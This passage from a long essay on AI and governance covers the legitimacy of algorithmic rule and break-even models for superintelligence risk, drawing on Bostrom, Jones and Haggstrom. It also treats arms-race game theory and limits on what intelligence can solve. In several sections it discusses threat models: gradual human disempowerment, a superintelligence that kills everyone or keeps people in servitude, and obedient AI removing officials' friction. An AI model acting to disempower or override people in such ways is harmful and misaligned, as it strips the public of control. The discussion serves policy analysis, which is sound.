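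One remedy is human review. European data protection law already gave people a right against some important decisions based only on automated processing. But reviewers can't correct reasoning they can't follow, and if only a few specialists can follow it, power passes to them. Danaher also considers giving everyone an AI assistant, which resembles Zuckerberg's proposal. He notes that top-ranked players could be a handicap in chess teams that paired a person with a computer, because they second-guessed the computer too often. A citizen with an excellent assistant might similarly do best by deferring to it, and understand no more than before.

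Danaher was writing mainly about data-mining systems that couldn't explain their outputs. A modern language model can defend a water plan in ordinary words and answer more objections than most officials have time for. This weakens but doesn't refute his claim that algorithms must reduce understanding, because a clear explanation may not describe what actually produced the answer. He also admits that algorithms can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and might be less biased than officials. He sees a trade-off between these benefits and the loss of understanding, and wants people to be sure they can accept it.

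Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so he thinks critics need a different argument against them. But even if an algorithm doesn't owe anyone an explanation, a council that installs one still does. If the system cuts off a family's water and the council can't tell them why, the council has failed in its duty to them.

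### A kind master

Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if everyone understood the system perfectly. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he compares three ideas of freedom. For Thomas Hobbes, people are unfree only when something prevents them from doing what they want. But then a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Isaiah Berlin avoided this by requiring every door to be open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit thinks that still isn't enough if a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will, because people then go through only with the doorkeeper's permission. He therefore defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other".

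His standard example is slavery. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he writes that slaves were unfree however much latitude their master gave them. He has also cited the American colonists, in remarks that Persuasion published. They still complained after Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, because Parliament claimed the right to impose such taxes whenever it liked.

A solver that could overrule a town, but did so only for the town's good, would be a doorkeeper of this kind. Making it kinder or more accurate wouldn't change that. A machine may not have a will, and Pettit doesn't count natural obstacles as masters. But if the solver is only a tool, the townspeople are subject to whoever commands it, which may be a company on another continent. To avoid having a master, the town must control the solver. Pettit thinks much the same about governments, which avoid being masters when citizens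 share control over them as equals.

Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* answers a 2023 challenge from Niko Kolodny, who doubts that non-domination explains what is wrong here. Kolodny puts more weight on people's objection to being the inferiors of other people. On his view, a machine that no person commanded might be less objectionable than a king, because no person would rank above those it ruled. That would reassure some people, but it would also mean that nobody could stop the machine.

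### Central banks and courts

Democracies already let unelected experts decide important things. Central bankers set interest rates that put some people out of work, and judges send people to prison. Brennan cites both to show that governments already demand competence from people in power. Estlund isn't sure he would reject the extra power of judges and appointed officials. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he says bosses can be legitimate, but that "because I know best" isn't what makes them legitimate.

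Central banks get their legitimacy mostly from the arrangement around them. A legislature gives a central bank a task, often because politicians don't trust themselves to keep interest rates sensible before an election, and the legislature can change that task later. The details differ between countries, but here is the usual pattern, compared with an AI system that makes decisions.

| | Central bank | Court | AI system that decides |
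|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Elected politicians choose its heads | Politicians or a commission choose the judges | The town picks a system, but a company shapes its character |
| Reasons | Minutes, forecasts, testimony to legislators | Written judgments, often with dissents | As many as anyone asks for, though perhaps not the real ones |
| Appeal | Almost none against a single interest-rate decision | Higher courts, up to a final one | A human panel, if it can check the work |
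| Removal | Fixed terms, and legislators can change the bank's task | Hard for judges, but legislators can rewrite most laws | Easy on paper, hard if nobody else can do the job |

A central bank offers almost no appeal, and many judges are very hard to remove. A town could vote to appoint an AI system to set water pressure or schedule repairs. It could publish the system's reasons, let residents appeal to a panel of engineers, and have the system's authority expire after two years. This arrangement seems no less legitimate than a central bank.

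The comparison with central banks and courts fails when the system is general. A central bank has a few instruments and a target that outsiders can check, and it doesn't also run the courts. A general problem-solver might set a town's water charges, hear the complaints about them and forecast what would happen if the town switched it off. Judges also disagree with one another in public, and a higher court can overturn a lower one. If an appeal against the system's decision goes to another copy of the same model, that copy will probably make the same mistake.

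### Whether people need problems to solve

Even if a system overcame every objection about authority, it could still leave people with less to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has advanced about as far as it can and machines do everything better than people. People would lose paid work, and much of their other effort could become unnecessary too. A machine or a drug could make them fit, find what suits them or help them understand things without the exercise, shopping or study this now takes. Bostrom asks what would then give a human life its purpose.

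His answer is fairly hopeful. People could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things they value for their own sake. They could also create artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole with a club instead of carrying it there. Other purposes would come from traditions and relationships, since a machine can't attend someone's wedding as their brother.

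A blunter reply to the worry is that people with cancer don't value the struggle for its own sake. Some later say that the illness taught them something, but they don't ask doctors to withhold the cure so that others can learn the same lesson. A climber who refuses a helicopter, by contrast, has chosen the climb and can usually turn back. People seem to value difficulty that they have chosen and can bear, and a solver could cure cancer without taking that away.

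Self-government is a less clear case. Mill thought that having a vote improves people, and some residents of a town surely find meaning in planning and arguing about its future together. But if their plan takes three years longer than the machine's, families without a home have to wait longer for one, and many of them never chose to have the town planned this way. The value people find in solving problems themselves is therefore a good reason to keep some decisions in human hands, especially where delay does little harm, but a poor reason to leave anyone sick.

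### Handing over control one step at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI system seizing power, and without a single moment when a society decides whether to hand it over. Most of the arguments so far are about such a moment. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they have needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a culture needs people to make and repeat its songs and stories. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will no longer need people and will have much less reason to treat them well.

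In the city with the dirty river, the council might first let an AI system run the pumps, then the billing, then the hiring of contractors. Each step saves money, and voters approve. The engineers retire and the city doesn't replace them. Eventually most of its revenue comes from taxes on a few automated firms, so the council has to worry about those firms leaving, but residents can no longer put pressure on the budget by threatening to strike or move away. Residents can still vote, but the firms pay for the campaigns, and AI systems write most of what residents read about the candidates. Kulveit and colleagues stress this kind of spillover, in which a loss of economic influence also weakens people's political and cultural influence. A council that foresaw all this might still delegate, because a neighboring city had done so and was attracting its businesses.

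The argument depends on how far people are treated well because they are needed. Societies look after many people whose work they don't need, including the very old and the severely disabled. But those people have relatives and fellow citizens with influence, and would be in a weaker position if nobody had influence. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial precedent. Many of them are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. This suggests that unresponsive government is not inevitable, and that it matters a great deal whether the safeguards exist before the money arrives.

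### Which role each objection reaches

Estlund's and Pettit's objections largely don't apply to an AI that only advises, since it doesn't rule anyone. Danaher's objection still applies, because a council that can't understand the advice can't really judge it. The worry about meaning also applies, and would be strongest for scientists, who might be given discoveries they had hoped to make themselves. A town can reduce both problems by asking several independent systems, keeping some experts of its own, and leaving some questions for people to work on.

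An AI that carries out decisions raises a problem that one that only gives advice doesn't. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree and resist from within. A clerk can delay an order to cut off a poor district's water, leak it to a newspaper or refuse to sign it. An obedient AI would carry out the order immediately. Some of this friction is mere obstruction, and a family waiting for a permit would be better off without it. But a mayor who no longer needs anyone's cooperation is more dangerous, even if the AI never makes a choice of its own. Giving these jobs to AI also makes gradual disempowerment a serious risk, because they are the jobs that made people necessary.

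Estlund's objection applies in full only to an AI that decides. Many people refuse AI decisions even when researchers tell them that the AI is more accurate, and his argument shows that they can do so without being confused about accuracy. Pettit's objection applies in full to a decision-maker that nobody can overrule. It applies much less to one whose authority ends each year unless the town renews it, provided the town can still run the pumps on its own.

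## How much danger the benefits would be worth

A yearly vote on whether to renew its solver's authority lets a town get rid of a system that keeps making bad water plans, but it can't protect the town from a system that kills everyone before the next vote. Many AI researchers think a superintelligence could do this. The argument that everyone would want a general problem-solver includes the premise that its dangers are acceptable. Nobody knows how likely such a disaster is, but economists and philosophers have calculated the highest probability at which the benefits would still be worth the risk.

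### The break-even risk

Suppose a woman values the rest of her life at V0 if nobody builds the system, and at V1 if somebody builds it and it works. There is also a probability p that it kills everyone, and death counts as zero. If somebody builds the system, she can expect (1 − p) × V1. This is more than V0 as long as p is below the break-even risk:

p* = 1 − V0/V1

The simplest way to measure these values is in years of life. If she has 40 years left and the system would raise that to 60, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If it would raise that to 1,000, the break-even risk is 96 percent. At that level, 24 launches out of 25 would kill everyone and the other would give her 1,000 years, for an average of 40, the same as she has without the system.

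The formula also implies that she should be indifferent between her present life and a coin flip that either doubles her remaining years or kills her immediately. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, grants that few people would accept this bet. One reason is that ten more years may matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries.

Many people also care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Suppose the woman discounts the future at 3 percent a year. Suppose also that her yearly chance of dying is constant in each case, and that she has 40 years left on average, 60 with the smaller gain, or 1,000 with the larger one. The break-even risk then falls from 33 to 15 percent for the smaller gain, and from 96 to 44 percent for the larger one.

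The formula also leaves out everyone who would live after her. If humanity's survival matters as much to her as 160 extra years of her own life, she would lose the equivalent of those 160 years in a disaster as well. She would then compare 200 years to 220 instead of 40 to 60, and the break-even risk would fall from 33 to 9 percent.

Averages hide large differences between people. If a system gave everyone 20 extra years, the break-even risk would be 67 percent for someone with 10 years left but only 22 percent for a child with 70. If half the population gained 40 years and the other half gained nothing, the average gain would still be 20 years, but the half that gained nothing would have no selfish reason to accept any risk. They would still face the same risk of extinction as everyone else, because nobody could opt out.

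### Wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction faster economic growth could justify. He started from the usual American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. Running the AI for another year therefore gains people 10 percent of their consumption, while a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times their consumption is an expected loss of 6 percent, so they should run it. As they get richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and they should stop once it is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent from the start,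 and they should never run it. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, they should run it for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer but face a one in three chance of extinction. Jones also tried a standard alternative in which well-being cannot rise above a ceiling, however much people consume. In that case, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

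In Jones's second model, society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. He calculates the highest acceptable risk by applying the break-even formula to the well-being of the whole population. The results below are for an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and for one that immediately makes consumption unlimited. The "longer lives" columns assume that the AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

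| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (coefficient of 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (coefficient of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the middle row, unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent. An average American life today scores 6 in that row, and a life of unlimited consumption scores only 7, so the break-even risk would be 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent, if the economy otherwise stood still. Ordinary growth would eventually provide about half of the same benefit without the AI, which cuts the figure to 7 percent.

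Longer lives would justify much more risk because, in this model, extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. A developer who could double lifespans would therefore have a much stronger case than one who promises only riches, which justify little risk to people who are already comfortable. Jones adds that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should be willing to accept more risk than rich people. People in rich and poor countries could therefore believe the same forecasts and reasonably disagree about whether to build the system.

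Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In one calculation with much less discounting and unlimited consumption, it falls from the middle row's 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, because more of the value at stake lies in the future that extinction would destroy. If the AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. This is partly because births in the model continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows, and each additional person adds to the total. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself has much less reason to accept that risk.

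In the model, a certainty that a tenth of the population will die is also no worse than a 10 percent chance that everyone will. Jones admits that many people would disagree, and that this could justify lower limits. He also leaves out the option of delaying until safety research has reduced the risk. In *The AI Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include a pause. Houlden reported in 2025 that the original code contained an error, and that in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

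### Whether to wait

Bostrom's paper is mainly about when to launch a superintelligence. He considers only people alive now, and argues that they aren't safe without one either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives them a longer expected life unless the risk of extinction is above 97 percent.

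When people can wait, they have to weigh the danger that safety research removes against the chance of dying before the launch, which is about 2.5 percent a year. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. The first year's delay is worthwhile if the risk is 50 percent, because it reduces the risk by 5 percentage points, but not if the risk is 5 percent, because the reduction is only half a point. By Bostrom's formula, the benefit and harm of waiting balance at a risk of about 19 percent, and a risk that starts at 50 percent would take 9.4 years to fall that far. Very fast research shortens the best delay because the danger soon passes, while very slow research can make waiting pointless.

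*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for an initial risk of 50 percent:

| Danger removed each year | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

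Bostrom concludes that long delays are seldom best, even when such assumptions change. That conclusion holds up well when safety research is fast, but when it is slow, an ordinary discount rate can change the answer from "now" to "never", and a guess about how good life will be afterwards can change it back to "now".

In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once the system exists and researchers can test it directly. In one scenario, the system is five years away and research removes 10 percent of the danger each year until then. The developers should then pause between building the system and deploying it widely, for 1.3 years if the risk is 50 percent today and for less than four months if it is 20 percent. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't claim that the models settle policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire,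 such as driving the work into secret military programs.

Bostrom also acknowledges that the best launch date differs between people. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch. An old woman might prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom replies that they might want an earlier one for her sake.

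### Preferences and consent

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper ignores future generations and measures mostly people's well-being, when many people also care about what happens after they die. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued similarly in the comments on the paper's online version that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that an average of expected life-years doesn't include these wishes.

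Bostrom replied in the comments that he meant only to work out what follows from one part of a more complicated ethics, and that he doesn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth. He also noted that governments spend far more on people alive now than on those who might live thousands of years from now. That is a fair description of budgets, but a person can care most about her own generation and still think the end of humanity would be much worse than everyone dying at the usual age.

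Some gambles may be worth taking even if we give weight to humanity's long-term future. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Binder also found that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger risks. Sharing safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer, because it could persuade a reckless developer to go ahead.

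Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient who agrees to heart surgery risks only her own life, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Haggstrom thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority. Bostrom answered a similar comment by saying that people can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide. But a study that leaves that question open can't justify a launch on its own.

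Another commenter pointed out that the models count death as the worst outcome. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might instead keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that would be worse than death, the break-even risk should be lower, but nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

### Getting the benefits another way

The break-even formula compares a world that has the system with one that doesn't, but the world without it can also improve. Narrower AI systems can help to find drugs or forecast floods, and societies can improve their institutions. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that a system useful against a problem like climate change would have to be more limited than a maximally intelligent one, which might take too long to calculate its answers.

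Suppose that a general system would give a person 60 years, and that narrower AI and better hospitals would give her 55 instead of 40. The break-even risk then falls from 33 to 8 percent. The narrower AI might be dangerous too, so a fair comparison includes both risks. A narrow system that gives 55 years with a 1 percent risk of disaster is worth 54.5 expected years. A general system that gives 60 years with a 10 percent risk is worth 54, so the narrow one is slightly better.

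The objection is much weaker if the general system would give people 1,000 years. Then, if the alternatives gave people 55 years instead of 40, the break-even risk would fall only from 96 to 94.5 percent. The answer would change much only if the alternatives also made people live far longer, or if there were good reason to doubt that the general system could.

In one set of calculations, Bostrom does assume that a medical breakthrough cuts the death rate to its lowest level before anyone launches the superintelligence. With a 50 percent initial risk, the best pause in one scenario then lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a lower discount rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although a good chance of one would be a strong reason to wait. He points out that new treatments have to go through long clinical trials, and that advanced AI short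 of a superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. Narrower AI is therefore not automatically the safe option, but there are many options besides launching a superintelligence now or never.

### Two states that would rather not build

So far, one person or a single imaginary planner has made the choice. In practice, several states and companies could build a superintelligence, and each has to consider what the others will do. Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to build one. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

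| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by abstaining. So whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had built.

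The risk of catastrophe can produce this situation even when both states see the danger clearly. Suppose each state values a world without superintelligence at 40, a world where only its rival has one at 30, a world where both have one at 45, and a world where it alone has one at 60. If one state builds, there is a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, and if both build, the chance is 15 percent. Counting extinction as 0, a state whose rival does not build can expect 54 if it builds and 40 if it does not. If its rival does build, it can expect about 38 if it builds too and 27 if it does not. Both states would therefore build and expect about 38 each, although each would have 40 if neither built.

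The fact that both sides built a superintelligence doesn't show that both wanted one. They would have built just as readily whether each preferred a world where both had one or a world where neither did.

In the original table, each state builds partly because it would like to be ahead, but fear alone can be enough. Suppose that building alone is worth only 2.5, so that each state would rather abstain if its rival does. If A thinks the chance that B will build is more than one in three, A still does better by building. Two states that both wanted to abstain could thus end up building because neither was sure of the other. Similarly, a government that spends heavily on AI, or a voter who tells a pollster that her country must stay ahead of China, may be afraid of being without the system rather than eager to have it.

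An agreement could help if the states could enforce it. In the original table, building is always worth 1 point more than abstaining, so a 2-point penalty would deter a state that expected inspectors to catch it more than half the time. Bostrom warns that a treaty could create a prisoner's dilemma in which some parties cheat through secret programs. But he thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. A government that rejected a pause even when it could verify that its rival had stopped would give much stronger evidence that it wanted superintelligence, or at least wanted to have it first.

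## How institutions solve problems, and where intelligence is what is missing

Any calculation of how much risk a general problem-solver would be worth rests on the assumption that it would solve problems. Whether it would depends on what is preventing a solution in each case. Intelligence helps most when nobody knows what to do, and much less when money or agreement is missing. Past problems, solved and unsolved, give some idea of how often each of these is the obstacle.

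### Smallpox

Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that cowpox could protect people against smallpox, and he claimed that his vaccine could rid the world of the disease. The last natural outbreak took place 181 years later, in Somalia in October 1977. A lack of will to use the vaccine may not fully explain the delay.

That is only partly true. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter by Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson, Isao Arita and others in the World Health Organization's (WHO) 1988 official history of smallpox eradication, reports that early vaccinations often failed, especially in hot climates. Scientists perfected a heat-resistant vaccine in the 1920s, but it was hard to make, and large-scale production of good freeze-dried vaccine began only around 1950. Knowledge was therefore part of what was missing for most of those 181 years. A superintelligence that found a cheap way to preserve vaccine in 1850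 might have saved millions of lives.

By the 1950s the industrialised countries had eliminated smallpox at home, and the main obstacle to further progress had changed. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease in the 1930s, but it kept arriving from neighbouring countries, so the government had to keep paying for protection. In 1958 Soviet delegates at the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, proposed a worldwide eradication programme and offered 25 million doses of vaccine. The assembly adopted the goal but set aside no special money for it. Until 1966, WHO had at most six medical officers working specifically on smallpox, one at headquarters and five in the field.

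That year the assembly voted $2.4 million a year for an intensified campaign, which began on January 1, 1967. About 10 to 15 million people a year were still catching smallpox, in 31 countries and territories. The campaign reached the last case in less than eleven years. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, estimates that the total cost was about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, with two thirds coming from the countries where smallpox was still spreading. The United States saves as much as its entire contribution every 26 days, because it no longer has to vaccinate people against the disease or treat it.

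Some historians dispute that the real work began in 1967. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) points out that the people who ran the intensified campaign also wrote its official history. It argues that vaccination between 1958 and 1967 had already reduced the disease considerably, and that this progress kept governments cooperating and justified a bigger programme. If this is right, the $2.4 million was less a turning point than the official history suggests, but the missing inputs were still mostly money, staff and government commitment.

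Intelligence also made a difference within the campaign. At first, many senior officials thought it needed only vaccine and good managers. Staff in western and central Africa then found that smallpox spread more slowly than most people believed, and that detecting each outbreak quickly and containing it was crucial. Of the 21 countries in that part of the campaign, 17 were free of smallpox within two years. An AI system that read every case report might have noticed the pattern much earlier. It would have had more trouble with governments that voted for eradication and then did little. WHO couldn't compel them, and its staff sometimes had to appeal directly to heads of state.

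Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. No animal carried it, the rash was easy to recognise, and survivors had practically lifelong immunity. Money and coordination might achieve much less against a disease without these features.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the hole.

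The warning alone wouldn't have been enough, because each country had a reason to leave the effort to the others. The treaty changed this by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Since the early 1990s, richer countries have also paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones switch. It helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to profit from selling the substitutes. The first version of the treaty required industrialised countries only to halve their use, but governments tightened it repeatedly as the evidence grew and the substitutes improved.

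A general problem-solver might have been most useful long before the treaty. CFCs went on sale around 1930, and a system that understood atmospheric chemistry could have warned against them before an industry depended on them. It could also have designed the substitutes. It probably couldn't have sped up the recovery much, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2022, a UN-backed scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

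### Proteins, Alzheimer's disease and mathematics

Other problems stay unsolved because nobody knows the answer. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need to know that shape to understand how the protein works. Finding it by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them, and in 2022 DeepMind published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Amodei cites AlphaFold as proof that AI can beat decades of careful physics modelling, though he grants that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

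AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century and put in a public data bank. The same program in 1975 would have had almost nothing to learn from. Prediction methods became the main limit on progress only after publicly funded science had supplied enough data.

The missing knowledge about Alzheimer's disease is harder to get. Researchers know that a protein called beta-amyloid is involved, but they still disagree about what causes the disease. Amodei expects AI to help by producing better measurement tools. He thinks there is a good chance that doctors will eventually be able to prevent the disease, although reversing existing damage may be very difficult. Much of the evidence has to come from patients, and it comes slowly. In the main trial of lecanemab, one of the few drugs that slow the disease, about 1,800 people took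 either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Those who took the drug declined 27 percent less than those who took the placebo.

Trials like this are large partly because the drugs are weak. As Amodei points out, a drug that works very well needs less testing because its effect is easy to tell from chance. He cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. A better drug could therefore shorten trials, even though they seem to have nothing to do with intelligence. Prevention is harder because Alzheimer's begins in the brain many years before anyone notices symptoms. A trial of a preventive drug has to run for years unless researchers first find an early sign that reliably predicts who will fall ill.

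Mathematics comes closest to requiring only thought, since a proof doesn't need patients or anyone's consent. Rittel and Webber called such problems "tame problems". Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, chose them for Epoch AI in August 2026, picking problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system had to write its answers in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

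Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one of them in 15 hours for $218, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts, mostly with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved by October 29. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

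A quarter of these open problems were solved in about three months, which would be very fast for curing a disease or negotiating a treaty. Mathematicians still need time to read the proofs and work out what they mean for the rest of the subject.

### Why cities lack clean water

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls an engineer from a leading AI company suggesting that AGI could soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want the streets torn up to lay pipes. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, water mafias also buy water where it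 is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices, and use violence against people who get in their way. He thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all of this but would have no way to overcome it.

He is right that ignorance of pipes and pumps isn't what holds cities back. But he also says people lack an "implementation plan" for the particular city, and a good adviser could write one. A clever enough plan would also reduce some of the obstacles he describes. Crews can often line old mains from the inside without digging up the whole street, and a utility can cut jobs gradually as workers retire. Suppose clean water costs $20 a month per household and most residents will pay only $12. If a better design cuts the cost to $15, the city still has to find the other $3, and the finance minister still has other priorities. If it cuts the cost to $11, most residents will pay the full cost,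 which leaves much less to dispute.

Technology sometimes gets around weak institutions. Amodei notes that mobile phones spread quickly in sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets, without needing philanthropy. People who bought one no longer had to wait for a telephone company to run a line to their house. A cheap household purifier might do something similar for drinking water, but it wouldn't carry away sewage or clean up the river below the tannery. If the mafia threatened the shops that sold it, the city would need police who weren't in the mafia's pay.

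Fukuyama also argues more broadly that growth depends on building things in the material world, where designers have to try, fail and try again. He goes too far in saying that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave. AlphaFold's predictions already save biologists some laboratory work. Even imperfect predictions can reduce the number of attempts, though somebody still has to build and test the design.

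### How much faster a project would go

Amodei accepts that such limits exist, and suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land, by asking how much a little more of it would add. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
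- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light.

He expects intelligence to get around most of these over time, for example through new laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He and Fukuyama therefore disagree mostly about how long this will take.

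Some arithmetic shows how much the limits matter until then. Suppose a city needs ten years to build a water system, and the first year goes on design. If an AI system produces the design instantly, the project takes nine years instead of ten, which makes it only 10/9, or 1.11, times faster. In general, if thinking takes up a share f of a project and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

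1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking is 10 times faster | Thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 times faster | 1.11 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |

For the water system, a superintelligence that thinks instantly is hardly better than an AI that thinks ten times faster than people. For a project to go ten times faster, at least 90 percent of it has to be work that AI can speed up.

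Amodei's forecast that the key discoveries in biology could come ten times faster doesn't strictly require individual projects to finish sooner, because he expects AI to work on many of them in parallel. A hundred nine-year projects that start together produce a hundred results, but none arrives before the ninth year. Those results would greatly benefit humanity, but they would probably come too late for someone who already has Alzheimer's.

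The formula also leaves out failed attempts. Suppose a team tests one drug at a time, each test takes five years, and one drug in ten works. On average, the team will wait 50 years for a success. If AI chose the drugs and one in two worked, the average wait would fall to ten years, even though each test still took five. So the formula underestimates how much intelligence helps when most of the time is spent on failed attempts, as in drug research. It is more accurate for waterworks, which usually work once they are built.

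### From writing code to using it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built their general view of AI, "AI as normal technology", around delays of this kind. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that AI's benefits and risks both arrive when people deploy it, and that many causal steps lie between an increase in its capabilities and that point. They think this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they describe "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic impact, such as the need to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a group of forecasters disputes much of this, including the claim that advanced AI would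 spread slowly.

Software is a good place to test these views, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves a record at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that carry out a whole task alone. For developers who adopted all of them, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 percent, projects worked on by 50 percent, and releases by only 30 percent.

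People still had to review the code and prepare it for release. The economists measure how well AI's output can replace this human effort using the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra AI output would be useless without more human effort, as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is not far from zero. They also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether people need longer to find them.

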